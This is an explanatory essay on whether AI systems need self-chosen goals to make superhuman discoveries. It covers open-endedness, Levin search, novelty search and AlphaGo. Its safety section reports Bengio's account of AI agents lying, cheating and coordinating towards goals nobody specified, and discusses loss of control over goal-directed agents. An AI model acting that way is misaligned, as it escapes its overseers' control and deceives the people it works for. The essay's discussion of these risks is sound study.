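# Superhuman discoveries made by AI under fixed, human-specified objectives

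## The claim that discovery needs self-chosen goals

Some AI systems have found game strategies, protein structures, algorithms and mathematical proofs that surpassed anything human experts had found. In the best-known cases, people defined success beforehand, and the system could not change that definition. Researchers who study open-endedness (the continual production of results that an observer still finds new and can learn from) think this approach has limits. They think superhuman invention requires a system that generates novelty endlessly, and some of them think the system must also choose its own goals.

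### How a search towards a fixed objective works

In most of these systems, a generator proposes candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the scores steer what the generator proposes next. Someone packing a car for a camping trip does both jobs. They arrange the bags, push down on the boot lid, and if it won't shut, keep the part that worked and rearrange the rest. Pushing on the lid takes seconds, so they can make many bad attempts. If the only test were to drive to the campsite and see what had broken, they would get very few tries and have to think much harder about each one.

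Computers widen that difference enormously. Cheap evaluators, such as the rules of a game, a test program or a proof checker (software that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows), can score millions of candidates. A laboratory assay is also an evaluator, but it is slow and expensive.

Here, a fixed objective is a goal or score that people set before the search starts and that the system cannot alter. For the packer, the objective is to fit in everything on the list and shut the lid. A superhuman discovery is a checked result better than any that human experts had produced by that date. The term describes the result and implies little about the system, so a program that can only play one board game can still make a superhuman discovery. Self-directed novelty, which is supposedly missing, is a system's own choice of which new things are worth pursuing, without a goal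 from outside.

### Open-endedness as a formal condition

The idea grew out of research on artificial evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, treat life on Earth as a very long run of a single algorithm that has never stopped producing new things. Programs that imitate it converge on an answer or stop producing anything new within days. The paper argues that this is partly because a program that selects for a score discards a precursor of wings if it doesn't yet help the creature walk faster. Researchers who build open-ended algorithms usually don't aim to solve a particular problem. Still, Stanley and his co-authors call open-endedness only a possible path to AI, perhaps *the* path.

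A team at Google DeepMind made it a requirement. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from a system that puts out a sequence of artefacts, which might be papers, aircraft designs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the artefact at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

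$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artefact. Somewhere further on comes another that this observer would predict even worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

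which means that the more of the history the observer has seen, the better they predict any given artefact. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

Two broken televisions show why both novelty and learnability are needed. One shows uniform static, which is learnable but offers nothing new once the viewer has learned the distribution of the noise. The other keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise, so it continues to surprise the viewer, but watching the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next. The output of a good research lab is both novel and learnable for a student elsewhere who reads it. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper the student reads makes the following ones easier to predict.

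Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and how long they watch it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they consider it open-ended only up to that point.

Neither formula in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness mentions goals. Their first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The artefacts are the successive strategies it produced in training. Experts found its moves improbable yet winning and could improve by studying them, and the program kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied the earlier ones. It did all this under an objective that people had set, which was to win at Go. Under this definition, AlphaGo is a narrow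 instance of open-endedness rather than a counterexample, and the definition does not support the claim that discovery needs self-chosen goals. Hughes and colleagues present agents that set their own goals as one possible extension of reinforcement learning (training by reward). They also remark that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives, but this is a tendency and not part of the definition.

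Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Foundation models, the large general models behind today's chatbots, typically learn from a fixed body of data, and an observer who can model that data will eventually stop being surprised. To go further, a system must produce knowledge that the data lack by forming hypotheses, testing them against some source of evidence and building on those that survive. Hughes and colleagues concede that a static dataset sufficient for superhuman intelligence could exist in principle, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, since people seldom record neatly how ideas and inventions came about. Their claim of necessity therefore rests on a practical judgment about data. The process they propose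 requires a generator of hypotheses and an evaluator to test them, but it doesn't determine whether the system or a human chooses the goal.

### Four versions of the claim

Others do put goals at the centre. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) builds the point into its definition: an open-ended intelligence must be able to transform its own purposes, and a system with fixed purposes remains constrained by them however sophisticated its reasoning becomes. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that in 2026 set up a laboratory for self-improving AI, wrote that its systems must turn from static tools into autonomous researchers. At least four different claims travel under this banner:

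1. No system with a fixed objective can surpass human experts.
2. Fixed objectives fail on ambitious goals because the path is deceptive, meaning that the score falls, or fails to rise, along the way that leads to the goal.
3. Systems with fixed objectives stay narrow.
4. Someone must choose the problems, and a system with a fixed objective cannot.

The claim that an AI must choose its own goals to surpass experts would be disproved by one case in which a system pursued a goal that people set and it couldn't change, and produced a checked result that no expert had matched. Hughes and colleagues don't hold this version of the claim, since they credit AlphaGo with narrow superhuman intelligence. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* uses strong language but doesn't go this far either, because a goal can constrain a system without keeping it below human level.

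The claim that only some goals are deceptive is harder to test. A list of successes cannot refute it, because a defender can always reply that those goals were not deceptive. That reply explains nothing unless deceptiveness can be judged independently of whether the search succeeded. Experiments that run goal-driven and novelty-driven search on the same task with the same budget are much stronger evidence than any single success.

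Hughes and colleagues' own objection to AlphaGo is that it is narrow. They say self-play alone cannot lead a system to science that combines insights from distant fields. The rules of Go kept the search manageable, and people find the resulting strategies interesting largely because people invented the game. But it isn't obvious that the fixed goal causes the narrowness. Another of their examples, POET, generates its own challenges by evolving terrains together with the agents that learn to cross them. They expect it to stall as well, once its agents can solve every terrain its encoding allows, so in that case the limit comes from the environment. An objective can also be both fixed and broad. For example, "prove whatever statement the user supplies" covers all of mathematics. The test for this version of the claim is whether one system, under objectives it cannot change, makes discoveries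 in largely unrelated fields.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the claim about choosing problems. It distinguishes searching within a frame from changing the frame, as people did when they invented negative numbers or the concept of entropy. By its criteria, a new concept is worth adding if it shortens solutions across a whole family of tasks by more than the length needed to state it, and if it makes some tasks solvable that the same search budget could not solve before. Machines already do this in a limited way. DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions and solves later tasks with the larger library, but people supply both the tasks and the evaluator.

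Cao and Yang see judging a new concept as the deeper obstacle, which they call the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but slow to apply, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. In other cases no existing evaluator can measure the concept's worth, because the problems that would show it cannot yet be expressed. They observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes few resources, as one would expect if the gap is real. A system could therefore outdo every expert on every problem people pose without refuting this fourth version of the claim. Yet the argument doesn't establish that the *system* must choose the problems, since people have always chosen them and could continue to do so.

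### Freedom over means and freedom over ends

A camper packing a car may load the heaviest bag first, set a subgoal of clearing the left side, or discover that small items fit inside the saucepan. These are choices of means. Leaving the tent at home so that the trunk shuts more easily, or deciding to stay in a hotel instead, changes the end. Much of the literature on autonomous discovery argues for more freedom to choose means, in words that suggest freedom to choose ends.

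According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), an AI scientist may generate its own questions within a domain while still being bound by human objectives, law, ethics, safety and resources. Deciding for itself what it is entitled to pursue would be a further step, which the paper calls "normative self-authorisation". The paper describes open-endedness as the most difficult frontier and calls for systems that notice anomalies, invent concepts and abandon unproductive programmes, all of which fit within a mandate from people.

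Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, wants AI that manages variation, evaluation and selective retention on its own over long periods, and has called for the full automation of creativity and discovery, The Decoder reported. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a Chinese news report on a talk Sutton gave that July, describes a design in which the agent learns from actions, observations and a reward. Sutton would give the agent full power to define its subproblems but keep the reward as the measure of success, so the agent would have very wide freedom over means rather than self-chosen goals. He also admitted that nobody can build the full design yet.

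The distinction between choosing questions and choosing purposes is not always sharp. An instruction as loose as "advance biology" leaves almost every choice to the system, and a subgoal can later become a field of study. Even novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates only for differing from earlier ones, needs a measure of difference, which its programmers choose. Still, the distinction matters for the fourth version of the claim, because showing that good research needs a system free to choose its own questions would not show that the system must also be free to choose its own purposes.

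### What the answer means for safety

Some proposals for safer AI depend on discovery without self-chosen goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger of losing control over AI comes from systems that combine intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would prevent most of the danger. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that estimates the probability of answers to questions. Its training objective is fixed and does not depend on how its answers affect the world. In research, it would weigh competing theories and propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart, and people would run those experiments and feed back the results. A system with a fixed objective can still be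 goal-directed, and a chess program counts as such because it prefers winning to losing. AlphaGo can thus show that discovery is possible without self-chosen goals, but it is harder to show this for Scientist AI, which must make discoveries without having any goals in the world.

Bengio and colleagues also describe how competition between companies and between states already favours more autonomous systems. If discovery required machines that set their own goals, a developer who declined to build them would fall behind, and its safer design would protect few people. If only the fourth version of the claim is true, people can keep choosing the problems, and the main drawback is slower discovery. Evidence of the risk from autonomous agents has also grown. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described recent incidents in which AI agents had coordinated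 towards goals that nobody had specified. Non-agentic design wouldn't remove that risk entirely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later formal argument for the predictor inside Scientist AI, offers guarantees against agency that arises within the predictor itself, but these don't stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

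## What theory says about search towards a fixed goal

Given enough time, a computer can solve any problem that has a checkable answer, without choosing goals or looking for novelty. Leonid Levin published a procedure that does this in 1973, as Chedid (2017) recounts in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. So a fixed objective does not, in principle, rule out any discovery that can be checked. Theorists disagree about whether a score leads a search with limited computation towards a distant goal or away from it.

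### Levin's universal search

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than one, whose product is a given thousand-digit number. Any proposed answer can be checked quickly by multiplying. Levin's procedure runs every possible program at once and checks each output. It can't divide its time equally among infinitely many programs, so it gives a program of $l$ bits a share of $2^{-l}$. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The procedure stops at the first output that passes the check.

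Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the time bound. If $p$ is any program that solves the problem for input $x$, the whole search takes at most

$$2^{l(p)} \cdot \text{time}^+_p(x),$$

where $l(p)$ is the program's length and $\text{time}^+_p(x)$ is its running time plus the time to check its answer. The bound holds for every program that works, including the fastest, even if nobody has ever written it down. The factor $2^{l(p)}$ doesn't grow with the size of the input, so theorists treat it as a constant.

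The constant is too large for the universal search to be practical. If a 100-bit program, about as long as twelve characters of ordinary text, solves the problem in a microsecond, the bound for the search is $2^{100}$ microseconds, or about three million times the age of the universe. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, points out that the theory of optimal search ignores constant factors, and infers that people must have efficient and widely applicable guessing methods built in. Hutter's algorithm cuts the factor to 5, but it adds a one-off computation whose time grows exponentially with the length of a proof that the fast program is correct. Hutter also notes that the algorithm doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

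Adapted versions do work. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical ones, which use a carefully chosen programming language, training problems of increasing complexity, and subroutines from earlier solutions. Each of these helps the search reach the right program sooner. The same arithmetic applies to any generator. If each independent try has probability $q$ of being correct, the search needs $1/q$ tries on average. Relevant knowledge raises $q$, and can do so without changing the objective.

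### Reward as a general-purpose goal

Levin's procedure makes no use of partial success, but reinforcement learning does. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, and argued that a simple goal becomes demanding in a rich environment. For example, an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects may have to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and eventually run a pebble company to do really well. Nobody has to list those abilities in advance. The paper's real example is AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, which received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

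If this is right, a fixed goal needn't keep a system narrow, because the breadth can come from the environment. But Silver and his co-authors make large concessions. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, accept that someone could build environments in which learning fails, and say that learning from a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

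TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its proponents repeated it instead of giving specific evidence. This criticism has some merit, since one can describe almost any ability, after the fact, as serving some reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that reward maximisation is not enough to explain abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence.

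*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that a single number cannot always represent conflicting aims. Suppose design A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, design B scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and design C scores 4 on both. If each design is ranked by a weighted average of its two scores, C always gets 4, while either A or B gets at least 5. No choice of weights will select C, even if everybody wants the balanced design. Vamplew and colleagues therefore want agents to receive several scores at once.

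Related work studies which tasks a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks correspond to no reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and action. For example, a robot might be required to turn the same way in two rooms, either left in both or right in both. A reward that makes both patterns optimal makes either turn optimal in each room, so it also permits turning left in one and right in the other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends such results to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and tasks defined partly by what an agent *could* do. *Reward Is Not Enough*, an online essay, describes a practical version of the problem, in which a young bird needs a signal that improves its song, but the same signal also affects how long it practises instead of looking for food.

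These are good reasons to doubt that one number suffices for a whole mind, but they give much weaker support to the claim that discovery requires self-chosen goals. People can fix several scores in advance as easily as one, and a reward can depend on history. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that a game such as Go may have a single, clear objective.

### Silver's later position

David Silver has since changed his view of where the reward should come from. Language models are usually rewarded according to a person's judgment of an answer, made before anyone sees its consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that this limits what an agent can discover, because it cannot learn a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. They propose basing the reward on measured consequences instead, such as exam results for a language tutor or the tensile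 strength of a simulated material.

Silver and Sutton also loosen the objective. A user might ask for better fitness, and a neural network would turn that request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the network. The score changes during learning, so it isn't strictly a fixed objective, but human feedback directs the changes. They present this as a sketch of one possible approach, and concede that earlier reinforcement learners never progressed from simulated problems with a precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

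Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its aim, according to a source in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026), is "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sovereign AI, a British government fund, has invested in it (Sovereign AI, 2026). Two of its private investors, Huang and Lin, describe a system with no pre-training or imitation that learns in "a world built to teach it" (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's value at $5 billion and reported that it planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

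The plan drops human data but keeps the reward. Someone still has to build a world in which the agent can keep learning new things, which is the difficulty Hughes and colleagues foresaw for POET. An investment of this size shows confidence in the idea but isn't evidence that it works.

### The argument from deception

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley drew nearly the opposite lesson from artificial evolution, in their paper *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) and their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Their argument goes roughly like this:

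1. An ambitious goal lies many steps beyond anything that exists, so a search has to pass through stepping stones, intermediate results that make later ones reachable.
2. Those stepping stones often look nothing like the goal.
3. A score that measures closeness to the goal will rank many of them below dead ends, and a search that keeps only high scorers will throw them away.
4. So a search guided by such a score will usually fail on an ambitious goal, and one that collects whatever is new is more likely to have the right stepping stone when it needs it.

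Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes. The engineers who developed the tubes were mostly interested in radio and telephone signals. A committee that funded only projects resembling a computer would have rejected their work.

The argument depends on how far the goal is from existing candidates. If a few changes to an existing candidate are enough, a search can try all the combinations and needs no stepping stone. Lehman and Stanley accept this and do not oppose using objectives for modest aims.

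It also depends on the score being uninformative along the way, which is harder to establish than it looks. A reinforcement learner can learn to judge a Go position by the eventual chance of winning instead of the stones captured so far, and so accept losing stones now. But it needs some successes to learn from. Nearly every game of Go has a winner, so a program that plays itself gets examples from the start, whereas a search for the first cure for a disease may have no successful example.

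There's another gap between the third step and the conclusion. A search can use its objective to decide when to stop and to decide which partial results to keep. Deception interferes only with the second use. Levin's procedure uses the objective only to recognise success, so no misleading score can trap it, though it requires an enormous amount of computation.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is novelty search, which rates a candidate $x$ by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar ones:

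$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it ends up. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains why this needn't amount to trying everything: a great many different control programs leave the robot in the same place. The same paper reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains.

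*Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration rests on programmers' beliefs, because they choose the description of behaviour. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too detailed a description can send the search into regions irrelevant to the task. Human judgement therefore moves from the score to the description of behaviour, and whether searching for novelty is feasible depends on how good that description is. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) also notes that novelty search cannot exploit a reward even when it finds one.

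### A puzzle with twenty bits

A small puzzle shows how deception and search effort interact. Each candidate is a string of 20 digits, each zero or one. Its score is the number of ones, except that the string of all zeros scores 21, the maximum.

A hill-climber starts from a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change if the score rises. It nearly always reaches the string of all ones, which scores 20, and stays there because every flip lowers the score. It has a 1 in 524,288 chance of finding the true answer, all zeros, which happens only if it starts there or starts with a single one and flips that bit first. Restarting doesn't help much, since each climb takes dozens of tests.

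Blind sampling uses the score only to recognize the answer. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 strings, so it needs about a million tries on average. That takes about 17 minutes at a millisecond per test, which is practical, but about 20,000 years at a week per test.

Fast tests make deception harmless here only because the puzzle is small. Each extra bit doubles the number of tests blind sampling needs, so a 60-bit puzzle would take about 37 million years even at one millisecond per test.

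### Theorems about diversity

Quality-diversity algorithms do much better on this puzzle. MAP-Elites, the most widely used of them, sorts candidates into cells by a description of their behaviour and keeps the best candidate in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, and stores the result if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there.

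Let the cells sort strings by their number of ones. Part of a proof by Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, then applies to the puzzle, although they wrote it for other problems. Suppose the stored string with the fewest ones has $i$ of them, out of $n$ bits. The algorithm picks that string with probability at least $1/(n+1)$. If it flips each bit with probability $1/n$, it removes exactly one of the ones, and changes nothing else, with probability at least $i/(en)$. The new string enters an empty cell, so its poor score doesn't matter. Adding up the expected waits gives at most

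$$e\,n(n+1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

tests after the initial ones. For 20 bits that is about 4,100, or four seconds at a millisecond each. For 60 bits it is about 47,000, or 47 seconds instead of 37 million years. If each test takes a week, though, the bound for the 20-bit puzzle is still 79 years.

The result depends heavily on how the cells are defined. Suppose they instead sort strings by how many positions match some arbitrary pattern of ten ones and ten zeros. The cells soon fill with strings that have at least ten ones, because those score best. To reach all zeros, the algorithm must then flip ten or more particular bits at once, which takes over a hundred trillion tests on average, far more than blind guessing would take.

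It is less certain what novelty search itself samples. Doncieux and co-authors (2019) hypothesised that in the long run it behaves like uniform sampling of the behaviour space, and Qian and colleagues cite this as a hypothesis, not a theorem. Experiments give it some support. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found that score-driven evolution explored a narrow region while novelty search spread out more evenly. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), the population came to cover the whole range of reachable outcomes.

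If the hypothesis holds and the behaviour is again the number of ones, novelty search would eventually draw each of the 21 possible counts equally often. The string of all zeros is the only string with its count, so it would turn up about once in 21 draws. But if the answer were one particular string with ten ones, it would share its count with 184,755 others. Assuming even sampling within each count, novelty search would then find it about once in 3.9 million draws, nearly four times less often than blind sampling would. The hypothesis also gives no limit on how long the search takes to reach this even sampling.

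Qian and colleagues' main theorems compare MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Both store the same number of candidates and alter them in the same way. In the ordinary algorithm, a new candidate replaces the worst one in the whole population if it scores better, whereas in MAP-Elites it competes only within its own cell.

Some problems involve choosing at most $k$ of $n$ items, where each extra item adds less benefit as the collection grows, as when sensors cover overlapping areas. With cells sorted by the number of items, MAP-Elites reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value, in an average number of tests that grows no faster than $n^2(\log n+k)$. If diminishing returns hold only approximately, the guarantee falls to $1-e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how nearly they hold, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one specially built instance, the ordinary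 algorithm needs exponentially many tests on average to get much beyond half the best value. Qian and colleagues prove a similar contrast for set cover, where the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every required element.

These theorems concern hard problems, but they support a narrower conclusion than "diversity beats objectives". In the sensor-type problem, the average is exponential because of extremely rare and very long runs, in which the ordinary algorithm starts in a trap and fills its population with copies of it. The theorem doesn't establish how a typical run performs. A small constant, $\delta$, sets the size of the trap. With $\delta=0.1$, the proof's lower bound stays below one test until $n$ passes roughly 200 million.

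The proof for MAP-Elites also follows the path of a greedy algorithm, which starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the item that raises the score most. When diminishing returns hold exactly, this method has the same 63% guarantee, even though it uses only the score. The score is therefore a good guide on these problems if the search builds up from small collections, and the cells help by keeping those collections available. People choose the cells, and the objective stays fixed throughout. The theorems support using variety to search for a fixed goal, but not letting a system choose its own goals.

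### How deceptive are real problems?

Theorists can construct problems in which following higher scores leads straight to the answer, and deceptive problems in which it leads away. They cannot tell which kind a disease with no known treatment or an unproved conjecture resembles. Measuring deception directly requires knowing the scores along the routes to the answer, and nobody knows those for an unsolved problem.

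Deception also depends on which moves the searcher can make. If the hill-climber had one extra move that flipped all 20 bits, the string of all ones would be a single step from the answer. A chemist who learns a new reaction gains a move of this sort, and an AI system trained on a field's literature might too. The same objective could therefore be deceptive for random mutation but fairly straightforward for a better-informed generator.

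The history of invention can't fill the gap by itself. People reached the computer through vacuum tubes, a route nobody had planned from the start, but that doesn't show that every planned route would have failed. The familiar examples are all curiosities that turned out to be useful. To estimate the value of collecting novelty, one would also have to count the curiosities that led nowhere, and few people have written their histories.

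## Demonstrations in games: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Board games provided the first evidence that a system with a fixed objective can surpass human experts, starting with backgammon in the early 1990s. These cases can't show how often such systems succeed, or on which kinds of problem.

### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated each side's chances of winning from the board position, and on each turn it chose the move that led to the best estimate for that player. After every move, the learning rule shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

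The network started with random weights, so its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the raw board played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added hand-designed features, and the network became much stronger than any earlier program. In a 40-game session, version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

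Overall, TD-Gammon only roughly equalled the best players, but in some positions its judgement was better. For thirty years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which meant moving one checker to a spot where the opponent would probably hit it, because it would start a strong blockade if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost checkers instead. After Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and did well in tournaments. By 1995, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

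The analysis was a "rollout", in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. Another rollout compared it with TD-Gammon's alternative, which gave up what experts considered the better defensive position but came out nearly a tenth of a point better per game. TD-Gammon chose the moves in its own rollouts, so they weren't an independent check. The opening split is better evidence because people also tested it in games against each other.

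For years, TD-Gammon looked like an exception. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote of "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated its success in Othello, Go or chess. Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. Games are quick to simulate, and a small change in the position usually changes the odds of winning only slightly. Tesauro adds that the dice force the program to see varied positions and help ensure that even random play eventually produces a winner. Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* describes a competitive player trained without Tesauro's learning rule. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple hill-climbing, which suggests that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the properties of backgammon.

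### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging a position. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at amateur level.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo in stages. A "policy network" first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions, and it matched the expert's choice 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself. The reward depended only on who won, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. During a match,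 AlphaGo used these networks to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1.

AlphaGo's self-play policy network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained to imitate human players. Yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when it used the imitation network to guide which moves it explored. Silver and his co-authors presumed that this was because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on the single best one. This gives some support to the value of variety, though the variety came from human games and served a fixed goal.

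### How AlphaGo Zero worked

AlphaGo had learned from experts, so one could argue that it merely refined what they knew. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used a single network with adjustable weights $\theta$:

$$(p,v)=f_\theta(s).$$

Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's parameters $\theta$ were random at the start, so both outputs were useless.

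Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one went down a tree of possible continuations, and at every position it took the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and

$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it, the sum is the number of simulations over all moves $b$ from that position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The bonus $U$ is larger for moves that have a high probability and have been tried in few simulations. It shrinks as more simulations take a move, so in a long search the choice depends mainly on $Q$.

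Suppose the network gives a conventional move a probability of 40%, and simulations put its value at 0.1. The program hasn't yet tried a second, stranger move, so it counts that move's $Q$ as 0. With $c=1$ and no other moves to consider, the strange move gets its first simulation after about 170 others if its probability is 1%, and after about a million if its probability is 0.01%. The search can therefore miss a good move if the network gives it a very low probability. To reduce this risk in training, the designers mixed random noise into the probabilities for the next move, with a weight of one quarter.

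When a simulation reached a position not yet in the tree, the network estimated its value, and the program used that value to update $Q$ for each move on the path. After the last simulation, the program chose its move according to how often the simulations had visited each one. Early in the game, it chose at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts, which kept the games varied. Later, it chose the most visited move.

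Each finished game provided training data. For every position, the program stored the search's move probabilities $\pi$, based on visit counts, and the final result $z$, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusted $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+\kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. For an estimate of 0.6, the penalty is 0.16 if the player won and 2.56 if the player lost. The second term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third, scaled by a small constant $\kappa$, discourages large weights so that the network doesn't just memorise its games.

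The method works because looking ahead usually yields better moves than the network would choose unaided. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves the network, which makes the next search stronger. The bonus for neglected moves is, in a sense, a built-in preference for novelty, but people fixed the formula, and the program explores only to find moves that win. As in the camping trip example, it is free to choose the means.

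### Results in Go

The first training run of AlphaGo Zero took three days and 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. This comparison is more informative than the 100–0 result because AlphaGo Lee also differed from AlphaGo Zero in its networks and its search.

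A second run trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used nearly the same method but had started from human games, and in January 2017 it had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. These results refute the first version of the claim, that a fixed objective can't take a system beyond human experts. People set AlphaGo Zero's goal of winning, and it couldn't alter that goal, but it learned no strategy from them.

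### Move 37 and the 3-3 invasion

The best-known discovery by either program came in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, so far from the edge that professional commentators initially took it for a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. After the match, Google reported a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. That estimate came from the policy network, which had learned to imitate people. AlphaGo's search chose the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee had thought of the program as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says on DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

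The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and it helped him get his only win. It's also hard to tell how much any single move contributed to a victory.

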